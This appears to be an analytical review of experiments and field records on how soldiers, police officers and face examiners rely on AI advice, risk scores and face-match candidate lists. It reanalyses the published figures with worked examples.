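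| Rounds with wrong AI advice (assuming half) | 20 of 258 = 7.8% | 143 of 796 = 18.0% |
| Wrong AI advice that contradicted a right first answer (rough estimate) | 20 of 199 = 10% | 143 of 414 = 35% |

The published rates of following wrong advice, 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for civilians, include rounds in which the advice was right, when nobody could have followed wrong advice. Leaving those rounds out roughly doubles both rates. That is why the regression, which uses only rounds with wrong advice, predicts rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The two pairs of figures therefore describe much the same behaviour, and in both the cadets' rate is less than half the civilians'.

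In some rounds with wrong advice, the participant had already given the same wrong answer and so could not switch to it. The last row of the table excludes these rounds by assuming that first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, when cadets got 77% right and civilians 52%. On that assumption, the gap between the groups is wider than in the published figures, because the cadets started with more right answers that wrong advice could change.

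The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that the two groups were equally averse. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals suggest that they counted all rounds with AI advice. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so cadets would have received advice in about 524 rounds. The AI would have contradicted their first answer in only about 262 of these. The reported total is 516. For civilians, the expected numbers are 1,560 and 780, and the reported total is 1,592.

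The totals therefore almost certainly include rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer. If so, in many of the 229 supposed cases of aversion among cadets, the cadet gave the right answer, learned that the AI agreed, and kept it. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, about 199 of the 229 would be of this kind. The other 30 or so would be real rejections, out of about 59 occasions when correct advice contradicted a wrong answer. The cadets' rate of under-reliance would then be about 50%, and the same calculation gives about 80% for civilians.

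These estimates are fragile, because they imply that civilians switched to wrong advice more readily than to right advice. That is odd and suggests that practice scores are a poor guide to the later rounds. But the estimates show that two groups can share a figure of about 44% and still differ greatly in how often they reject good advice. Neither figure is evidence of aversion to algorithms in particular, since the cadets switched about as often for the AI (6.5%) as for the human analyst (6.1%).

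### Why did the cadets make fewer mistakes?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more careful. The cadets scored higher on AI background, averaging 0.41 against 0.25 for the civilians. But neither AI background nor attitudes to AI significantly predicted who followed wrong advice in the regression. Being a cadet still made a difference after adjustment for both, so the cadets' advantage probably comes from something other than these two factors.

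Skill at the task is one possible explanation. People who can identify the aircraft have a reason to reject bad advice that people who are guessing lack. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may remove only part of its effect. Effort is another possible explanation. The cadets' course director invited 529 of them to take the survey for a small amount of course credit, and 236 completed it. The civilians were also spread over nine countries, while the cadets all attended one American academy.

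The surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the aircraft task had not changed and the average person's understanding of AI was still at an early stage. But they also write that greater exposure to AI tools since 2022 undoubtedly explains some of the cadets' higher scores. If exposure to AI changes how people rely on it, as Horowitz and Kahn claim, civilians tested in 2025 might have behaved differently too. The experiment therefore can't establish that these cadets resisted wrong advice better than these civilians because of what West Point taught them.

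This difference would not have shown up in how much the two groups said they trusted AI. On a trust index from 0 to 1, the cadets scored 0.61 and the civilians 0.59. The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits but also more worried about its dangers, and they were less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than people.

### Deciding whether to fire

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more switching in a simulation of drone warfare. In their first experiment, 135 civilian participants each completed 12 trials. In each trial they saw eight images in succession for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall the symbol. A humanoid robot, either physically present or projected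 on a screen, agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgement 58.3% of the time and the corresponding decision about whether to kill 61.9% of the time. Their first judgements were right in 72.1% of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed, so they would have done much better if they had ignored it.

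If the participants' first judgements were equally accurate whether or not the robot later disagreed, the published figures imply that they switched to the robot's advice in about 72% of the disagreements where it was right and about 53% of those where it was wrong. That gives a d′ of about 0.50, so they could distinguish good advice from bad to some extent. But they gave way too easily, since the robot was right in only 28% of the disagreements.

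Uncertainty seems to have mattered a good deal. Participants who kept their judgement after a disagreement had rated their initial confidence at 66 out of 100, and those who reversed it had rated theirs at 49. Reversing did not raise their confidence. People who thought the robot more intelligent were also more likely to follow it, which suggests they were responding to its apparent competence and not just being polite. The robot's physical presence made no detectable difference.

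Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and it was, given the robot's actual accuracy, but participants had little chance of knowing that accuracy. The robot said it could make mistakes, but nobody told participants during the task whether their answers or the robot's were right. Someone who is unsure of their memory may reasonably defer to a machine built to process images. The experiment shows that people in these conditions accept an unproven machine's answers too readily, but not whether they would keep doing so after seeing how accurate it had been.

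An Australian experiment produced nearly the opposite result. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to act as gunners controlling a remote weapon. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who came into view. Some people carried a weapon, others a camera or a phone. The researchers added correct labels to some clips, false labels to others and none to the rest, imitating software that detects and names objects.

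The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the right decision. The design could in principle have detected over-reliance, because a false label calling a camera a weapon would test for it directly. But the sample was small, so a moderate benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed. In the sharper footage of the first set of clips, the estimated effect of correct labels was 0.00 with a standard error of 0.21. If these are log-odds, the usual scale for such models, the data are compatible with correct labels lowering a 70% success rate to about 61% or raising it to about 78%.

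Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes. But on the same reading of the model, the trainees often misjudged what they saw. Its coefficients imply that, in those clips, they made the right decision about 93% of the time when the person had a rifle but about 29% when the person had a camera. The right decision with a camera was to hold fire, so they apparently shot most of the people carrying one. A correct label could have helped them a great deal, but they seem to have made little use of it.

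This may be partly because the researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong. Across the full set of scenarios, false labels were as common as correct ones, so trainees who ignored every label would have done no worse on average. The trainees also had to decide whether someone showed hostile intent, and correctly labeling an object as a camera only partly answers that question.

### Approving strikes and rating trust

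*Black Box Warfare* (Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a replica of a targeting decision-support system and compared its recommendations with intelligence from human analysts. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially when expected civilian harm was high. More detailed information eliminated the difference.

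*AI for Military Support*, a post by the security writer Schneier (2026), reproduces the article's abstract. The abstract describes the added detail as "explainable AI" features and attributes more thoughtful evaluation to them. A commenter who read the article says that participants in the second experiment saw three points of source data.

Shereshevsky concludes that the study found no evidence of automation bias. This is correct in the sense that participants did not defer to the machine more than to a person. The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, set out this comparison. But people can still defer too much to a machine even if they defer to it less than to a person.

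Suppose that an AI and a team of analysts each nominate 100 targets, of which only 40 are sound. Officers approve 70 of the analysts' targets and 60 of the AI's. They are more reluctant to follow the AI, but they still approve at least 20 of its unsound targets. If seeing the source data then leads them to approve 70 of the AI's targets, they approve as many of its targets as of the analysts', but at least 30 of those are unsound. If 80 of the AI's targets had been sound, the same increase could have been an improvement.

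Higher approval therefore does not show better judgement. To find out whether the added detail helped people tell sound targets from unsound ones or only made them more willing to approve strikes, researchers would have to compare approval rates for both kinds of target, with and without the detail. According to the reader's comment on Schneier's post, men, conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary also approved more strikes. If so, approval partly reflects a person's willingness to use force, whatever they think of the evidence.

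The study still bears on the common claim in legal and ethical writing that people who approve targets will rubber-stamp AI recommendations. At least in a survey, telling these personnel that a recommendation came from AI made them more hesitant. Shereshevsky himself calls it a single study with clear limitations.

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) ran a conjoint experiment in October 2023 with senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. This type of survey randomly varies several features of an imaginary product to measure how much each one matters. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war. The descriptions varied in purpose, precision, autonomy, regulation, civilian deaths, soldiers saved and other features. After each description, the officer rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted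 to a scale from 0 to 1.

Average trust was 0.70 when the technology had the highest precision and 0.59 when it had the lowest. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust by 0.31 at the highest level compared with the lowest. Whether an adversary had adopted the technology made no clear difference.

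The officers' trust therefore depended on some features that should matter. But civilian deaths affected it nearly three times as much as precision did, which suggests the officers were partly rating whether the technology was acceptable, not just whether it would work. An officer can reasonably say they distrust an accurate system that kills many civilians.

Lushenko argues that his results contradict claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. The results can't settle that question, because the officers never received a recommendation they could accept or reject. The scenario also provides little evidence about the strategic decision-making he wants to explain. It describes army forces adopting a technology for use against a peer adversary, and several of its uses, such as strikes and communication relay, are battlefield tasks.

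### How can these results all be true?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the measures. The studies also gave people very different chances to check the advice.

| Study | What participants could check | What the researchers measured | Can it detect over-reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Features of an aircraft, sometimes hidden | Changed answers | Yes, but the main result mixes good and bad changes |
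| Kahn and colleagues | Features of an aircraft, visible in the easier rounds | Changed answers after right and wrong advice | Yes |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Only their memory of a symbol | Reversed judgements and decisions to fire | Yes |
| Dobos and colleagues | The person and object on the screen | Right and wrong decisions to shoot | Yes, if the effect is large |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Details supplied with the recommendation | Approval of strikes | Not from approval alone |
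| Lushenko | Nothing, because there was no recommendation | Stated trust | No |

Access to independent evidence probably explains much of the difference between the results of the drone simulation and the Australian experiment. In the drone simulation, the symbol had gone by the time the robot disagreed, so a doubtful participant could learn nothing more from the target image, however long they looked at it. The Australian trainees could look at the person and the label together, with almost no effort. The cadets had more evidence than the drone participants but less than the trainees, because they briefly saw an aircraft whose features they had just learned.

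Visible evidence isn't always enough, since Skitka's students could also see the correct gauges. But the students were doing several tasks at once with an aid that was usually right, while the trainees had only one thing to watch. Easy access to evidence seems to help when people have attention to spare and some reason to use the evidence.

Horowitz and Kahn also found more switching in the harder aircraft rounds. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. In Holbrook's experiment, the less confident participants were likewise the ones who gave way. A person who is bad at a task may be right to take advice more often, so this pattern is harmful only when the adviser is no better than the person.

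These experiments provide limited evidence about the effects of time pressure. Participants in the drone simulation reversed their judgements most often, and they had unlimited time to deliberate. In the aircraft task, Horowitz and Kahn varied time limits and hidden features together to set the difficulty, so comparing easier and harder rounds can't isolate the effect of time pressure. None of the six studies reproduced the fatigue, danger or competing duties of an operations room.

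A less obvious limitation is the quality of the advice. The advice was right about half the time in the two aircraft studies and the drone simulation, as were the labels in the Australian scenarios. Random advice makes over-reliance easy to measure because it produces plenty of errors. It also favours sceptical participants, since anyone with some skill at the task should nearly always ignore it. An army would be unlikely to field such a system. Lyell and Coiera's review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The cadets' low error rate might therefore rise over months of work with a system that is right 95% of the time.

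Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser, so they can't say whether participants would have deferred to a person just as often. The Israeli researchers did include one, and found that participants deferred less to the machine than to the human. For the cadets, whether advice came from a person or a machine made almost no difference. People could rely too much on a machine in a hard task and still prefer a human source, because they might rely too much on the human as well.

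## Do police officers follow AI predictions and risk scores?

In a Dutch survey experiment, police officers trusted a machine's advice a little less when it contradicted their professional judgement. In Spain, police who assess the danger to victims of partner violence reportedly leave the computer's risk level unchanged in about 95% of cases. Both findings could be true of the same officers, who might trust advice slightly less when they disagree with it but still rarely override it.

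### Advice that fits an officer's judgement

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, analysed answers from 124 Dutch street officers. Each read up to three scenarios in which suspects had fled a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing. A mock AI, based on a system the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of two places to intercept the suspects, and the officer then chose between them.

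The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which location they would favour. For the robbery, they favoured the location near the motorway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars. The AI recommended either the favoured location or the other one, at random, and gave either a short reason or none. The officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7.

| Average trust (number of answers) | No explanation | Explanation |
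|---|---|---|
| Advice matched officers' usual judgement | 5.26 (56) | 5.25 (76) |
| Advice contradicted it | 4.73 (72) | 4.98 (90) |

Officers trusted advice 0.38 points more when it matched the usual judgement (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62), a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Explanations raised trust by 0.13 points (−0.13 to 0.40). The study was too small to settle whether prior judgement matters far more than explanation, as Selten and colleagues conclude, because the interval for explanations also includes 0.38.

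Officers' average trust in advice that contradicted their views was still well above the scale's midpoint of 4. Selten and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they also write that officers only trust recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

The evidence on what officers did is weaker. Each extra point of trust raised the odds of following a recommendation by about 28%, but the interval runs from 1% to 62%. The published regression implies that officers followed about 58% of recommendations overall, and that a 0.38-point difference in trust corresponds to a difference of only about two percentage points in how often they did so. The paper does not give separate rates for matching and contradictory advice, which would have tested its main claim directly. Neither location was objectively correct, so the experiment can't show whether the advice officers rejected was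 good or bad.

### The trouble with following only agreeable advice

Selten and colleagues attribute their result to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. But some loss of trust in contradictory advice is reasonable, because an AI may be less reliable when it disagrees with the officer. In the earlier worked example with 100 images, the AI was right in 92% of the cases where the operator agreed with it, but in only 62.5% of those where they disagreed.

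But if that officer follows the AI only when it agrees, the officer will reject its advice in 40 of 100 cases. The officer's final answer is always the same as the first one, so the officer gets 70 decisions right, as many as without the AI. The AI could have corrected a mistake in 25 cases, and the officer rejected its advice in all of them. A supervisor might still take the 40 rejections as a sign of independent thinking.

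An AI recommendation that matches the officer's own choice could still help the officer decide how much to commit to it, for example by sending more cars to the chosen road. It could also make the officer more confident in a shared mistake. Such mistakes are more likely if the AI was trained on crime records that reflect officers' own habits.

### When the agreeable advice matches a stereotype

Following advice because it matches a prior belief is more harmful when that belief is a prejudice. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) use the term "selective adherence" for people's tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 to 1,345 participants each. In the first, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and they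 were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This bias was about the same for algorithmic and human advice, so the problem probably lies in how people treat advice in general.

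The third experiment, with civil servants, found no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but selective adherence may also be weaker or less general than the second experiment suggested. None of the three experiments tested police officers specifically.

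If selective adherence occurs in policing, an algorithm that treats two groups equally can still lead to unequal decisions. For example, it might flag 20 people in each of two equal groups, and officers might act on 16 flags in one group and 10 in the other. Neither a check of the algorithm's output nor the overall acceptance rate of 65% would reveal this disparity.

### Explanations in text, in pictures and in both

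Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested whether the form of an explanation matters. They recruited 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 online participants with no police experience. In each of eight rounds, participants read notes from a fictional police diary, chose a crime hotspot to patrol, saw an AI's choice, and then made a final decision.

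One group saw only the AI's choice. The others also received an explanation as text, a visual display or a mix of the two. The explanation gave the AI's confidence, the weight of factors such as past crime and geography, and a similar earlier case.

The retired officers who saw hybrid explanations reported average trust of 61 on a scale from −100 to +100, compared with 41 for the other officers, but their decisions were no better. The difference in trust is uncertain because an even split would put only three officers in each group. One officer in the no-explanation group had rated their prior trust in predictive policing at 2 out of 10, which could have lowered the average of so small a group. Among the 180 lay participants, the form of explanation had no detectable effect on trust or on any measure of whether that trust was appropriate, though they rated visual and hybrid explanations as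 more useful than none.

The retired officers chose the correct hotspot in about four of the eight rounds, and the lay participants in about three. The researchers designed the rounds so that always following the AI would give four correct answers and always following the diary notes would give five. The lay participants would therefore have done better by always following either source.

The design also gave explanations little chance to help. The researchers classed the AI as highly trustworthy in four rounds and less trustworthy in the other four, but it was right in two rounds of each kind. If the explanations conveyed that classification, they could not help participants decide when to follow the AI. The experience recorded in the notes was a better guide, since someone who followed the notes when they reflected long local experience, and the AI otherwise, would have got six of the eight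 rounds right. The failure of explanations here is therefore weak evidence about explanations that do distinguish good advice from bad.

The paper's title comes from participants' written answers to open questions. One retired officer wrote that predictive policing is "fundamentally wrong because you cannot train a system to do policing", and Mehrotra and colleagues quote the remark about a "fundamentally biased system" as support for that view. The retired officers' average prior trust was 7.2 out of 10, so most did not begin as sceptics. Still, the objection is serious. Explaining why the AI chose one hotspot doesn't address the concerns of someone who thinks the underlying crime data are biased or the whole practice is wrong. That person's distrust may be warranted, and a display that reduced it would not be an improvement.

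Half of the retired officers wrote that they reasoned for themselves before looking at the AI's choice. By contrast, 12 lay participants said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the AI's answer because checking it was too much work.

### VioGén and the figure of 95%

VioGén is the Spanish Interior Ministry's system for protecting women who report violence by a current or former partner. At the time of an outside audit in 2022, its risk score did not use machine learning. An officer marked 35 indicators as present or absent, and the software added up their weights and assigned one of five risk levels: "unappreciated" (no apparent risk), low, medium, high or extreme. The level determined how much police protection the woman received. Officers could raise the level but not lower it.

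Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers keep the risk level the system computes in 95% of cases. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, had no access to the ministry's data and took the figure from a 2014 thesis by Jorge Zurita Bayona. González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas list him as a collaborator on their book about the system, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, so the figure probably did not originate with VioGén's critics. It describes how officers treated an earlier version of the questionnaire than the one the ministry introduced in 2019.

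Eticas also writes at one point that 95% of officers chose not to alter the score. This is different from officers leaving 95% of scores unchanged, because a few officers may be making most of the changes.

The ministry says VioGén supports a professional's decision. Its procedure guide, the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020 VPR5.0-H y VPER4.1* (2020), describes a risk assessment as a probabilistic estimate, not a prediction of the future. Eticas replies that a risk level officers almost never change is in practice an automated decision. Before its audit, Eticas had offered the ministry a free, confidential internal audit. Eticas says officials received the idea well but did nothing about it.

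The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated as low risk in Madrid in 2022. The police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection. Her husband spent one night in custody and killed her seven weeks later. The article also says that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* says the system performs reasonably well but reports that some officers rely on it blindly.

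A killing after a low rating does not prove that the officer relied too much on the system. In the first half of 2021, police received 70,723 reports of partner violence, and partners or former partners killed 21 women, some of whom may never have reported anything. Because these killings are so rare, even a good assessment will rate some future victims as low risk. An officer relied too much on the system only if they had, or could have obtained, grounds for a higher rating.

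Eticas comes closer to evidence of error with court records of 126 women who were killed between 2009 and 2019 after reporting violence to the police. Of these women, 71 had received no protection order. Eticas treats these 71 as women whom VioGén rated too low, but acknowledges that the records also reflect judges' decisions. The records do not show what the officers knew, either.

### What a 95% acceptance rate can mean

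An acceptance rate alone isn't enough to detect over-reliance, as with the strike approvals in the Israeli experiments. For example, three police stations might each assess 100 women and raise the risk level in five cases.

| Station | Levels that were too low | Of these, levels officers raised | Overall acceptance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 95% | 0% |
| B | 20 | 5 | 95% | 75% |
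| C | 5 | 0 | 95% | 100% |

The acceptance rate is the same at all three stations, even though Station A's officers corrected every mistake, Station B's corrected a quarter of them, and Station C's raised five levels that were already adequate.

Two features of VioGén make its 95% acceptance rate even harder to interpret. Officers cannot lower a risk level they think is too high, so some of the acceptance may be compulsory. Officers also fill in the questionnaire, so one who believes a woman is in danger may mark a doubtful indicator as present and get a higher level without overriding anything. The record would then show only that the officer accepted the level, even though the officer's judgement had affected it.

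The ministry could separate these possibilities by having specialists reassess a random sample of cases without seeing the computed level. It would then know how often the level was too low and how many of those cases officers caught.

### Why the surveys and the records differ

Part of the difference in acceptance rates comes from how often officers already agree with the recommendations. Suppose an officer accepts every recommendation they agree with and half of those they don't. If they agree with 90% of recommendations at work, they will accept 95%. In the Dutch experiment, where 55% of recommendations contradicted officers' usual judgement, the same officer would accept about 72% without being any more sceptical.

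Officers also need grounds for disagreeing with a prediction or score. The Dutch officers knew from experience how suspects escape. Many of the Spanish officers may have lacked comparable experience, since Eticas reports that only 2,000 of the roughly 27,000 involved in VioGén specialised in gender violence. Their judgement could still help, because women and lawyers told Eticas that the questionnaire gives too little weight to psychological abuse and online stalking, which an officer may hear about in the interview.

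Disagreeing with the computed risk level also takes officers more time at work than in a survey, where it takes one click. Police had to reassess a low-risk case every 60 days, a medium-risk case every 30 and a high-risk case every 7. Raising a case from low to medium therefore doubled the reassessments, and raising it from medium to high more than quadrupled them. Higher levels also required extra protection. Eticas cites a 2020 article reporting that officers relied more on the computed level when the pandemic increased their workload, but gives no figures.

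Paperwork can also encourage officers to keep the computed risk level if they have to justify only changes. Eticas recommends requiring a written justification whether or not officers change the level. This would remove that incentive, though busy officers might paste the same sentence into every file.

The effect of blame is harder to predict. If a low risk level proves wrong, an officer who kept it can blame the software, but overriding it is a personal decision. However, VioGén only lets officers raise the level, so an officer who expected blame for a death would have good reason to raise it whenever in doubt. If officers really raise it in only 5% of cases, they may not expect much personal blame, or scarce resources may matter more to them. Eticas says it is unclear who is responsible for the final level, and none of these studies measured officers' fear of blame.

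Rules on when officers may deviate from a system probably also affect how often they follow it. Selten and colleagues cite a comparison of similar crime-prediction systems in the Netherlands and Germany. Dutch police treated theirs as a "helping hand", while German officers had less freedom to depart from their system's recommendations. Where officers have less freedom, a high acceptance rate may reflect the rules more than the officers' trust.

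## Why do officers accept false face matches?

A face search returns a list of people who resemble the suspect, unlike VioGén, which gives a police officer a single risk level to keep or raise. Usually most or all of the people on the list are innocent. When an officer accepts a false match, the person typically looks very much like the suspect, and later checks often test only that resemblance again.

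### From a photograph to a suspect

A search runs roughly as follows:

1. An investigator submits a probe image, which is a photograph of the unknown person, often a still from a surveillance camera.
2. The software converts the face into a template, a list of numbers that represents its appearance.
3. It compares this template with the template of every image in a database and gives each pair a similarity score.
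4. It keeps the images that score above a threshold, or simply a fixed number of the highest scorers.
5. It displays these as a ranked candidate list, often with the scores and sometimes with biographical details.
6. A person compares the probe with the candidates and chooses one or none.
7. The chosen candidate becomes an investigative lead, meaning a name for detectives to look into.

The similarity score is not the probability that two photographs show the same person, and its scale depends on the software. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) used a research system that counts any score of 0.4 or more as a match. In the test images, one pair showing the same person scored 0.42, and one pair showing different people scored 0.39. Someone who read these scores as percentages would see almost no difference between the pairs,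 yet the system classified both correctly.

### Ten false candidates from an excellent system

Suppose police search 10 million images with software that has a false match rate of one in a million. That is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. Each search makes 10 million comparisons, so it returns about 10 false candidates. If the culprit has a 50% chance of being in the database, and the software finds 90% of the culprits who are, a search returns an average of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 true candidates. The share of candidates who are the culprit is then

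0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 10) = 4.3%.

| Images searched | False match rate | Culprits found, if in the database | False candidates per search | Share of candidates who are the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 90% | 1 | 31% |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 90% | 10 | 4.3% |
| 40 million | 1 in a million | 90% | 40 | 1.1% |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 70% | 0.1 | 78% |

The error rates here are invented, but 40 million is a realistic database size. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes a Florida database that 221 agencies can search, with about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driver's licence photographs.

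If the culprit is on the list, they will usually rank near the top, so the first person listed is more likely to be the culprit than the average candidate. But ranking can't help when the culprit isn't on the list. In the example with 10 million images, the culprit is missing from 55% of lists, so an officer who always chose the most similar face would choose an innocent person at least that often.

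A stricter threshold, as in the last row, removes most of the false candidates but misses more culprits. Investigators may prefer a looser one because a missed culprit can leave a crime unsolved, whereas a person can supposedly reject false candidates later. Investigators who choose a looser threshold therefore rely mainly on human comparison to prevent false matches.

A low error rate can also be the wrong measure for an officer to rely on. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* cites a trial in which police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces with live cameras. The system raised 209 alerts, and eight were incorrect. The police published an error rate of 0.0009%, which is the share of all scanned faces that produced a false alert. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the share of alerts that were false, which was 3.8%.

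### Why the wrong faces look right

Face recognition software picks candidates out of millions of people for their resemblance to the suspect, so even the false candidates look closely like the suspect, which a person picked at random rarely would. A larger database will usually contain closer look-alikes. The same thing happens with fingerprints. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) cites the false identification of a suspect in the Madrid train bombings. The two prints were remarkably similar, and investigators found the similar print only because a computer could search tens of millions.

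*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) measured how well people judge such lists. Commercial software searched more than a million Australian passport photographs and returned the eight most similar to each applicant. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or answer that the applicant was not there.

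Untrained participants were right on 47.6% of the lists. Passport officers who used the software in their daily work were right on 48.1%, and seven specialist facial examiners on 69.1%. Since the applicant was missing from half the lists, anyone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, which is higher than the passport officers' score.

The time limit probably doesn't explain these results. In an earlier experiment by the same team, students with unlimited time got between 39% and 45% right, depending on the applicant's age. The number of years an officer had worked at the passport office didn't predict accuracy either. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, so choosing staff by testing them may improve accuracy more than waiting for them to gain experience.

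The examiners missed the applicant about as often as everyone else, but when the applicant was present, they chose a wrong face about 20 percentage points less often. Choosing a wrong face is the error that leads to wrongful arrests. The study included only seven examiners, so the size of their advantage is uncertain, and White and colleagues could not tell whether it came from training or natural ability. Police may also have a harder task, because passport photographs are much clearer than most surveillance stills.

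### How the display sways the comparison

The software can also influence how people judge the faces it returns. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked volunteers to judge 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people" and believed the label was an earlier decision by a computer or a human. Half of these volunteers saw a given pair labelled "same person" and the other half saw it labelled "different people", so the labels contained no useful information.

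| Label shown | Different people judged the same | Same person judged the same | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 |

The labels mainly changed how much resemblance people needed before they answered "same person". Howard and colleagues found no reliable change in sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell matching faces from non-matching ones, though a small drop remains possible. Computer and human labels had almost identical effects, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's.

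These rates give a rough idea of how much an untrained reviewer can improve a candidate list. In the search of 10 million images, a reviewer who wrongly accepts 19% of false candidates and rightly accepts 70% of true ones would accept an average of 1.9 innocent people and 0.32 culprits per search. Culprits make up 4% of the candidates before the review and 14% of those accepted, so even a fairly good comparison of faces leaves most of the accepted candidates innocent. If the display makes the reviewer behave as if every candidate carried a "same person" label, the share of culprits among those accepted is a little under 12%. Real reviewers usually choose at most one candidate, and trained examiners should do better.

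Telling people how accurate a system is does not solve the problem. Hua and colleagues truthfully told 129 online participants that a simulated system was right on 92.3% of face pairs. The participants' accuracy rose from 65.3% before they saw the system's answers to 78.9% afterwards, but they would have done much better by always following it. On the pairs the system got wrong, its advice made them less accurate. Judging by the published counts, their final answers were right on only about a quarter of those pairs, and wrong on about one in six of the pairs the system got right.

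Participants changed their answers more often when they saw the faces for 2 seconds than when they saw them for 10 seconds, but they did not accept significantly more of the system's errors. That comparison is weak because the system made only two errors at each viewing time.

Candidate lists usually include scores, and some include a person's criminal history. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) tested the effects of both on 149 online participants. Each participant compared a probe image with three candidates, all presumably innocent, and could choose one or none.

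In one task, the candidates had randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the candidate with 98 as most similar to the probe, but chose the three about equally often. In the other task, each candidate had a randomly assigned biography. Of the 84 participants who chose someone, 51% chose the man with convictions for similar crimes and 23% chose the man who had served in the Coast Guard. Another 26% chose a man who, according to his biography, had been in prison when the crime took place.

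Stewart and Kukucka conclude that both the scores and the biographies impeded identification, but their data show an effect of the scores only on perceived similarity. They suggest that a story may sway people more than a number does. Their design can't settle this, because the faces were all white in the score task and all black in the biography task. Participants' attention was also poor, since 86% made at least two errors in a six-item check of what they had seen. Some of those who chose the prisoner may have noticed that he had a record but overlooked his alibi.

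The fingerprint study by Dror and Wertheim is more realistic because its 23 working examiners did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers added 160 crime-scene prints to the examiners' normal casework, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidates, and varied whether and where the true match appeared. In 55,200 comparisons, the examiners made 49 false identifications, or 12 after the researchers removed possible clerical errors. The false identifications clustered at the top of the lists. How often examiners missed the true match depended on its position only when they compared the prints quickly. In further experiments, altering the scores had little effect on the examiners.

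Dror and Wertheim attribute the clustering partly to the ranking itself, noting that some examiners chose a wrong print near the top although the true match was further down. This gives their explanation some support, but the wrong prints seem to have stayed in the computer's order. If so, the ones near the top were also the closest look-alikes, and the examiners may have chosen them for that reason.

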